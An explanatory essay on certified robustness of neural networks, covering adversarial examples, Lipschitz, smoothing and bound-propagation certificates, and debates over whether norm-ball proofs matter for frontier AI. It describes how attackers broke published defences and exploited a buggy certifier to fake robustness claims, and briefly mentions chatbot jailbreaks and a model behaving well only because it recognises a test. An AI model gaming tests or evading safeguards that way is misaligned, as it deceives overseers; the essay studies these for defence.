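# Does certified norm-ball robustness matter for the safety of advanced AI?

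## What a norm-ball certificate proves

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning that produces proofs about how small changes to a neural network's input affect its output. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most work in the field concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "truck". The label with the highest score is the prediction. A certificate for a picture proves that no change smaller than a stated size alters that prediction.

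### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

The field began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that produced one. In one set of photographs, the changes were almost invisible, yet AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

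Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise harmed networks far less than deliberately chosen changes did. When they added noise so strong that a person could hardly read the handwritten digits, a network still got about half of them right. Deliberately chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. These results also meant that a network could pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail against somebody who chose the disturbance.

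To study the problem, researchers need a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and by how much. They usually measure the change with a norm. If the attacker adds δ₁ to the first pixel value, δ₂ to the second and so on, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any δ. All inputs within distance ε of a picture form the norm ball of radius ε around it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples for pixel values from 0 to 255 that are scaled to between 0 and 1 for the network. An ℓ2 change of size 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value through its whole range, a hundred values by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

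Researchers soon proposed defences against adversarial examples, but most did not last. Attackers usually find these examples by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that all claimed to hold against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance by adding random changes to the input or a step with no derivative. This stopped the standard attack from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or averaged the gradient over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences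 completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

By 2020, defenders were testing their work against attacks tailored to it, called adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, and concluded that no single attack strategy would have been enough for all of them. The best-known defence that has survived is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it still holds up in tests, though it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

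Athalye and colleagues point to an asymmetry behind this history. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that none exists, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a digit classifier on a picture of an eight, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two hundred gradient steps from each of ten random starting points failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a picture within the same limit that the network labelled "two".

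### Robustness, soundness and completeness

A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists inside the ball. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, set out the definitions that most of the field uses. Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x. The classifier is ε-locally robust at x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

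The word "local" matters here, because the statement concerns one input and its neighbourhood, and says nothing about the next picture.

A certifier takes a network, an input and a radius ε and tries to prove that the network is ε-locally robust at that input. It is sound if it certifies an input only when the network is ε-locally robust there, so its certificates are proofs. It is complete if, whenever it withholds a certificate, it can produce an adversarial example inside the ball. Most practical methods are incomplete, so they may fail to certify an input that is robust.

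Researchers summarise a classifier by its certified robust accuracy at radius ε, which is the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that also have a certificate at that radius. This figure is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because an incomplete certifier may fail to certify some robust inputs. Accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more inputs. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, the best attack fails on 60 of those, and a certifier succeeds on 40. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, and no future attack within the radius can push accuracy on these pictures below 40%. The certified figure depends on the certifier as well as the network, so the same network can score differently under two methods.

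### Why exact proof is expensive

A certifier that is both sound and complete is hard to scale to large networks of the most common kind, which use the ReLU, an operation that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, the whole network reduces to linear algebra, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their algorithm avoids checking most of these by considering a ReLU's two cases separately only when it must. With it they proved specifications (precise properties of the output), for example that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

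Deciding whether some input in an allowed region produces a forbidden output is NP-complete, so every algorithm for this problem is probably slow in some cases. A proposed input can be checked quickly, but a method that found the answer quickly in every case would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems, and no one knows such a method.

The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses of the form "A or B or C", where any of the three parts may be negated, and solving it means making each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Katz and colleagues give each variable an input of 0 or 1 and compute each clause with a ReLU as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three parts. This equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up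 the clauses, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes the sum equal the number of clauses. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, because values in between could reach that sum without solving the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, later found and repaired flaws in this proof and showed that the problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. A certificate concerns the opposite question, whether the network's output meets the specification for every input in the region. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), that version is coNP-complete rather than NP-complete. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving that one output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard for a one-hidden-layer network over any region that contains an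 open set, which includes every norm ball.

These statements are about the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to certify, especially if it was built for that purpose. The three methods below take advantage of this in different ways.

### The Lipschitz certificate

The first method bounds how fast the scores can change. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

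for all pairs of inputs, so that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The prediction can change only if the gap closes. For the ℓ2 norm, the certified radius is

radius = margin / (√2 · L).

The factor of √2 arises because, when the list of scores moves a Euclidean distance D, the gap shrinks most if the leading score falls by D/√2 and its rival rises by D/√2. The gap then shrinks by √2 · D. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for other norms. For ℓ∞, the factor is 2.

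If a classifier with L = 1 gives a picture two highest scores of 1.20 and 0.86, the margin is 0.34 and the certified radius is 0.34 / √2, or 0.24. Papers on such networks often report results at ε = 36/255, or 0.141, which is enough to move one pixel value by 36 steps out of 255, or a hundred of them by 3.6 steps each. A certificate at that size requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20, so this picture has one. The formula gives no information about distances beyond 0.24, and the nearest adversarial example may be just outside the certified ball or much further away.

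The certificate is deterministic and, according to Brau and colleagues, takes a single forward pass, the same computation that produces the prediction. The difficulty is knowing L and keeping it small. Networks built by stacking standard layers have a Lipschitz constant, except those that use ordinary attention, the central operation in language models. The easiest way to bound this constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the example from 0.24 to about 0.0002. The true constant may be far smaller, but the certificate can use only a proven bound. Designers therefore build 1-Lipschitz networks, in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product never exceeds 1 regardless of depth. This limits which layers they can use. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position*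 that these certificates are often smaller than those from randomized smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing

The second method works with any classifier f, whatever its internal structure. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the majority label. This procedure defines a new, "smoothed" classifier. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the underlying network may remain as fragile as before.

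Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(0.99), for example, is about 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with probability 0.99. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. If the vote were 0.8 to 0.2, it would be 0.42.

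The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Shifting the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap. We know only how often f returns the winning label in the old cloud, so the proof has to allow for the least favourable f that fits this fact. That f is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Under it, the winner's vote share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, and this stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). Cohen and colleagues also proved that this bound is tight, meaning that for any larger shift, the smoothed answer changes for some classifier with the same vote shares, so only further knowledge about f could enlarge the radius.

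Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, which makes the certificate probabilistic. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. The chance that a certificate was false was at most 0.1%. On 2019 hardware, this took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and 110 seconds per image for the much larger ImageNet collection. The number of samples also limits the radius: even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises that limit but makes the pictures harder to classify.

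Making a prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, but the procedure abstained (declined to answer) on 12% of inputs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. They note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still force abstentions by pushing the vote close to even, which may matter if a system depends on getting an answer.

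### Bound propagation

The third method tracks a whole set of inputs through the network at once. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, every value inside the network gets a lower and an upper limit. Gowal and colleagues start from an ℓ∞ ball, in which each pixel value lies between x − ε and x + ε. Suppose the values entering a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b. The values leaving it have

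midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W| r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU is simpler still, because one applies it to the lower and the upper limit separately. At the end comes a comparison of the lowest possible score of the predicted label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the first is larger, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

Interval arithmetic is deterministic and sound, and it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Its bounds are loose, though, because it treats every value as if it could vary independently of the others. For example, if an input between 0.4 and 0.6 passes through two identical ReLUs and the next layer subtracts one result from the other, the answer is always exactly zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network the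 final range is often too wide to prove anything.

More precise versions replace the boxes with linear bounds, which keep some of the relations between values but take more time and memory. Verifiers can then recover completeness by branch and bound. If the bounds are inconclusive, the program picks a ReLU, treats its two states as separate cases, tightens the bounds in each, and repeats. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, took first place in the 2026 edition of the annual contest. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, and the contest sets a time limit for every problem. Ladner and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers, call neural network verification an open problem.

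The contest report also cautions that verification results may be unsound, because many verification algorithms reason about real numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. For an input very close to a decision boundary, the rounded calculation can land on the other side from the exact one, so the verdict may depend on which software runs the network. The contest now fixes one reference program so that such cases are at least reproducible, which its organisers describe as a compromise.

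### Training a network to be certifiable

These methods certify little on a network trained only for accuracy. Certified training builds the certificate into the objective. Gowal and colleagues use interval bounds to compute the worst-case scores, with the correct label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound, and penalise the network for errors on these as well as on the clean picture. They begin with clean pictures alone, then slowly enlarge ε and increase the weight on the worst-case term until the two terms count equally. This training made interval bounds, which are loose for an ordinary network, tight for theirs. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses a simpler method for Lipschitz networks, adding √2 · c · L to every score except the correct one during training, so that the correct score must lead by enough to certify radius c. For smoothing, Cohen and colleagues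 trained the base network on noisy pictures. Gowal and colleagues warn that networks trained against one kind of bound tend to be easy to verify only with that kind, so they evaluated theirs with an exact solver and counted a picture as a failure when the solver ran out of time.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Whatever the method, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" by a wide margin, the same formulas give a large certified radius for "dog". Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. Certified robust accuracy guards against this by counting only correct predictions, but it requires known labels, which are available for test pictures but not for the inputs a system receives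 in use.

A norm-ball certificate proves only that no attack exists inside the ball, up to the limits of computer arithmetic and, in the case of smoothing, a small probability of error. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly take in text, produce long answers and carry out tasks with software tools. The worst outcomes that people fear from them look little like a classifier changing an image's label under faint noise. Mangal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that companies were deploying uncertified models and that few had adopted certified defences, but argued that the work was worth continuing. Cullen and colleagues answered two years later that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Both were writing chiefly about classifiers, so it remains unclear whether any of this research informs the safety of frontier models.

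## The case that norm-ball certificates matter for advanced AI

The fullest defence of norm-ball certificates is a 2023 paper by Mangal and colleagues, written when chatbots were already in wide use and attackers had already found ways round their safety training. In it, they argue separately for making models robust, for studying norm balls, and for preferring a proof to a good test result. Somebody could accept that robustness matters and still think that norm balls are the wrong way to study it, or that proofs are not worth the effort. So we need to know whether each argument supports certificates, norm balls or only robustness research in general.

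### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. An attacker who can change an input in any way can also change it slightly, so a model that fails against slight changes fails against that attacker too. They list attacks that fooled working systems: spectacles that defeat face recognition, patches that make a driving system read a stop sign as a speed limit, and web content that slips past an ad blocker. They treat the gibberish strings that made ChatGPT answer harmful requests as the same kind of attack.

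The argument depends on the attacker controlling the raw input. Mangal and colleagues report the objection that the usual threat model is unrealistic, since few real attackers can set every pixel and none has to keep the changes small. The spectacles and patches, for example, are large, visible changes to a few parts of a scene. Someone who uploads an image file to a chatbot controls every pixel, so the argument applies most directly to models that accept images as well as text.

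A model that fails a norm-ball test has a real weakness, but one that passes may still fail against a bigger change. An attack is enough to expose a failure on the test, so certificates become useful only for a model that might pass.

Mangal and colleagues dispute some people's expectation that larger models and more data will remove adversarial examples. They argue that these examples lie away from the inputs that occur naturally, so collecting more natural inputs need not cover them. They add that the largest classifiers and generative models of 2023 still had adversarial examples, especially after standard training. These points are a reason to work on robustness, but they do not favour proofs over adversarial training.

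### Conceptual soundness

Their next argument is about the reasons behind a model's answers, and it starts from a thought experiment by Klas Leino, one of the paper's authors. Two classifiers correctly label a photograph of a dog, but the second does so because it detects a tennis ball in the picture, and tennis balls often appeared beside dogs in its training data. It therefore labels a cat with a tennis ball "dog" as well. Mangal and colleagues call a model conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would recognise as good reasons for the answer, and they consider this essential to trusting any model, however well it performs.

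An adversarial perturbation changes a network's prediction even though it has no meaning to a person. The network must therefore be using something in the input that people don't, and so it is not conceptually sound. If this is right, small-ball robustness matters even without an attacker, because a model needs it to reason in terms that people share.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence for the connection. The match between the pixels that most affected a classifier's error and the features people notice was much closer in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The adversarially trained networks had no certificates, so the benefit came from robustness training rather than certification.

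The tennis ball also shows the limit of the argument. Because the ball is large, removing it takes a picture far outside any norm ball that researchers certify. The second classifier could therefore have a certificate for every photograph in the test set and still mistake cats for dogs. A certificate rules out only one kind of bad reason for an answer, faint patterns. It would not rule out the failures that worry people about advanced AI, such as a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

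Mangal and colleagues also claim benefits for whole systems. In research on machines that steer by camera, more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine, and models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. A certificate could therefore mark the predictions that deserve more trust, but the evidence is only a correlation from perception systems with a narrow task. They also credit norm-ball robustness with better transfer to new tasks, easier interpretation and better handling of unfamiliar inputs. These too are mostly reasons to train robust models rather than to certify them.

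### Why a norm ball and not something closer to meaning

Norm balls don't capture what people mean by "the same picture". Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel but not the subject. Mangal and colleagues answer that the tools carry over. The set of rotated photographs is not a norm ball, but each one can be described by a single number, its angle, and the angles within ten degrees of zero do form a norm ball. A prover can treat the angle as the input and the rotation as an extra first step of the network. The same method works for other changes that can be written as a formula with a few adjustable numbers.

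This supports the mathematics of certification more than the use of pixel distances, and the method works only when such a formula exists. No one has a formula that generates every rewording of a forbidden request from a short list of numbers.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that gap and build their next argument on it. They say that general similarity of meaning cannot be formally specified. The obvious substitute is a second model that judges whether two inputs mean the same thing, but then the proof depends on that model, and an attacker can look for an input that fools both models at once. A norm ball captures similarity only crudely, but a proof can use it because it is formally defined.

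This is a good defence of norm balls, but it implies that the properties people most want from an advanced system may be impossible to prove. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, raised the same difficulty in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers in about 2024. Image researchers had the simple objective of keeping the original label, but Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise, and said that he did not know how to write it. Mangal and colleagues conclude that we should certify what we can specify, whereas Carlini expected people to claim robustness without being able to define it.

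### A proof against attacks that nobody has invented

The argument unique to certificates is that they end the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. Mangal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the accuracy of a deployed model. Suppose that natural inputs come from some distribution, that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, and that no change of size ε alters the true label of a natural input. Then no attack that changes these inputs by at most ε can push accuracy below the certified robust accuracy on the unchanged inputs. Test images give an estimate of that figure, and with 10,000 of them a standard statistical bound puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value, with 95% confidence. A system that certifies each input as it arrives can also refuse any input it cannot certify.

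The theorem assumes an attacker who can alter inputs but not choose them. Carlini explained why this matters in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview. The best adversarially trained classifiers get perhaps 50% to 70% of inputs right under attack, and he said that even at 70%, an attacker can try four times and one attempt will probably work. (The chance is 76% if the attempts are independent.) Certified accuracy has the same weakness. If 60% of inputs have certificates, an attacker who can pick the starting input will pick from the other 40%, unless the system refuses those.

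A certificate also depends on the program that issues it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable faults in a well-known Lipschitz certifier by Leino and others. One was a bug in how it calculated the Lipschitz constant of networks with small weights. An attacker who chose a network's starting weights could make the program certify inputs that were not robust, even after robust training from those weights. The attacker could then post the model online with a false claim of robustness, and anyone who checked it with this certifier would believe the claim. Another fault came from rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. The paper presents a certifier whose code is itself proved correct. Proof can therefore end the contest between attackers and defenders over perturbations, but attackers may then target the certifier,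 which has to be protected by careful software engineering.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that certification is useful mainly for networks trained with it in mind. They report that the best methods for certifying an existing network could take five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of cases, even on a small network. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018) had found something similar for digit classifiers, where two faster methods gave certified error rates above 90% on networks not trained to suit them. In one of these networks, perturbing a typical image could push 75% of the hidden units across the ReLU's switching point, compared with 20% in a network trained for certification. Developers who want such certificates for an advanced model would therefore have to train for them rather than add them afterward, which raises the question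 of how much ability the model would lose.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In 2023, certified robustness seemed to require a large loss of accuracy. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) reported that the best deterministic ℓ2 certificates on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% certified robust accuracy, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% plain accuracy. Few developers would accept that gap if it were unavoidable.

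Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in which a classifier can be very accurate on ordinary inputs but almost always wrong under a small attack. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but averaging many of them reduces the noise. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average lies around 0.03 on the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, here 0.06, can shift the average to around 0.03 on the wrong side, which makes its sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

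A classifier therefore has to choose between the weak features, which are accurate and easy to attack, and the strong one, which is safe and right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ,

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

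Critics object to the example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this kind of random noise is unbounded, so inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close together. The theorem also requires an attacker who can change inputs by at least the distance between the centres of the two classes. Mangal and colleagues add that robustness makes no sense when two almost identical inputs can correctly have different labels.

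Yang and colleagues propose a different assumption, ε-separability, under which any two inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. They checked it on four image collections, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training pictures with different labels was 0.212 apart. Attacks in the literature usually use ε = 0.031, for which the assumption requires a distance of only 0.062. On a subset of ImageNet, after they removed a few duplicate and very noisy pictures, the closest such pair was 0.180 apart, and the required distance was 0.010.

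When natural inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, Yang and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate and robust classifier. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. A natural input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2ε from every other. After a change of less than ε, it is still less than ε from its own class and more than ε from the rest, so its classification stays the same.

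This refutes the claim that image benchmarks force a trade-off, but the result is weaker than it may seem because the construction uses every possible member of each class, which a learner does not know. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, the best current models may get their accuracy from brittle features that robust training would take away. The result also assumes that the task's classes are separable. Yang and colleagues warned that curated benchmarks could create a false sense of security and that real tasks would be more complicated. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction to a language model is a small change that ought to change the answer.

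### A function that is easy to certify

Even if accuracy and robustness are compatible, certification might still fail, because fast certifiers miss many robust inputs. Leino proved that this too is avoidable in principle. For any classifier F that arises from a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, let d(x) be the distance from input x to the nearest point where F's label changes. A new function can give the label F(x) a score of d(x) and every other label a score of 0. This function assigns the same labels as F, and its margin at each input is exactly the distance to the nearest change of label.

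What remains is to show that the gap between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Move the input from x to x′, a distance δ. If the label stays the same, the distance to the boundary cannot have changed by more than δ. If the label changes, the straight line from x to x′ crosses the boundary at some point a. Then d(x) is at most the distance from x to a, and d(x′) is at most the distance from a to x′, so together they are at most δ. The gap therefore never moves by more than the input does, and the simple check "is the margin at least ε?" certifies every robust input and no other. (Leino bounds the gap between scores directly, so the factor √2 in the usual formula drops out.)

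This does not contradict the hardness results for exact verification, which concern a given network. Leino lets the learner choose among all the functions that have the same decision boundary. Checking robustness then takes little compute because the function's score already encodes whether the prediction is robust, but the difficulty moves to training. Mangal and colleagues note that the existence of an ideally robust function does not show that learning one is easy, or even practical.

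Leino found an obstacle in commonly used networks. A network built from ReLUs or similar units is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces, whereas the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve. His example has two inputs and a boundary where the larger of them equals zero, which makes a right-angled corner. Two hidden neurons can represent this boundary exactly, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. But at the point (0.4, 0.4), the margin is 0.4 and the true distance to the boundary is about 0.57, so at ε = 0.5 the check fails even though the input is robust.

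The problem grows with the number of dimensions. When ten flat pieces meet at a corner like this one, more than 99% of the points that the check rejects in the small cube opposite the corner are robust. With a hundred pieces, it can reject a point whose distance from the boundary is ten times ε. More neurons help, because many small flat pieces can approximate a curve. In Leino's two-input example, 20 hidden neurons did better than two, but near-perfect certified accuracy took 200, a hundred times as many as the boundary itself needed. Leino cautions against extrapolating from a toy example, but he also suggests that size alone may help less than hoped, because training rounds off the corners near training pictures and test pictures may be near other corners. He recommends smooth units instead.

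Yang and colleagues found the same weakness with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, one of their adversarially trained networks labelled 93% of training pictures correctly under attack but only 44% of test pictures, so its robustness did not generalise well. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which studies 1-Lipschitz classifiers, likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. The theory does support the main point of Mangal and colleagues, that no known result rules out an accurate and certifiable classifier on separated data. Whether anyone can train one at the scale of a frontier model is an empirical question. Mangal and colleagues mention language models only as a hope, if someone builds a transformer (the standard design of such models) with a useful Lipschitz bound.

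### What researchers took with them to language models

Another argument for the field comes from the experience of some researchers who built or broke image defences and now work on language models. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper that gave randomized smoothing its tight certificate, presented attacks on chatbots in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023). He joked that he had thought he was out of adversarial attacks until they pulled him back in. Two years later, he wrote in the abstract of *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (Kolter, 2025) that developers must be able to "strictly enforce desired policies" for their systems. That aim is close in spirit to certification, though the abstract does not mention certificates. The recent progress he listed was in resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse), in safety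 measures during early training, and in preventing others from copying a model through its outputs.

Carlini's lessons are mainly about evidence. In his talk he described a defence from a leading security conference whose own code showed accuracy rising under attack, a sign of a mistake in the test. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. He was worried that researchers still get the testing of image classifiers wrong, even though they know more about it than about anything else in adversarial machine learning. He also defended imagining an attacker when the real worry is an accident. He argued that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user cannot do it, the model is unlikely to do it by chance. In the interview he said that the same kinds of lesson had helped his students break models designed to resist harmful retraining,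 although many of the techniques were different.

Norm balls have a use that Mangal and colleagues do not emphasise, and that does not require certificates. They pose a problem precise enough for researchers to find out when they are wrong. Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and that he thought nobody in the world could do the same for a language model. Text offers an attacker fewer possible inputs than images do, so it might be easier to defend, but he doubted that anyone would be able to tell. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, often because of weak evaluations, and that the move to language models has made matters worse.

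The same history can count against the programme. By Carlini's figures, researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers in ten years on a task that any five-year-old can do, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 2020. He advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without also solving adversarial examples, because otherwise they would fail. He did not tell them to take up certification or to finish the norm-ball problem first.

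## The case that the norm ball is the wrong thing to certify

Critics of norm-ball robustness argue that few attackers have reason to limit themselves to tiny changes, though Mangal and colleagues defend it as a minimum requirement for security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

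### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve in the input, and look for a realistic example of each.

| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Submit something that looks genuine | Entering a building in disguise, past face-recognition cameras and guards |
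| Deliver content of a certain type | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Nothing, since any input will do | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match will put up with a crop, a thick border or a recording filmed off a television screen, so the pirate doesn't need to keep the change small. A spammer who draws an advertisement as an image starts from nothing, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the same point about malware in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021): it doesn't need to resemble any particular harmless program as long as it evades the detector. They advised researchers not to focus too heavily on any one simplification, and to study visible attacks and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. They also asked for better certification methods.

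In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker instead receives a random picture from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios these papers used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. But an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down without knowing any machine learning, and designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway because the wind blows some over. Likewise, a driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera could coat the licence plate with a clear spray sold to overexpose photographs of it, which would also work when people review the pictures.

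Attackers may still prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept this but note that an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one or start from another input. They also allow that a realistic case for the standard rules might emerge later.

This leaves open whether robustness to tiny changes helps against larger ones. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who helped establish the norm-ball test, meant it as an easy-to-score toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences trained directly on the norm in question and did not seem to carry over. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which norm-ball robustness did improve robustness to other changes.

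Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The defence was an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues altered only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from the ink, so that the digit stayed readable. The network's accuracy under this attack was 0%. When they instead drew a random line across the picture, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error. They also pointed out that the background changes were so large in every norm that a ball big enough to include them would contain pictures of other digits. Better robustness within the standard norm-ball limits was therefore unlikely to stop the attack.

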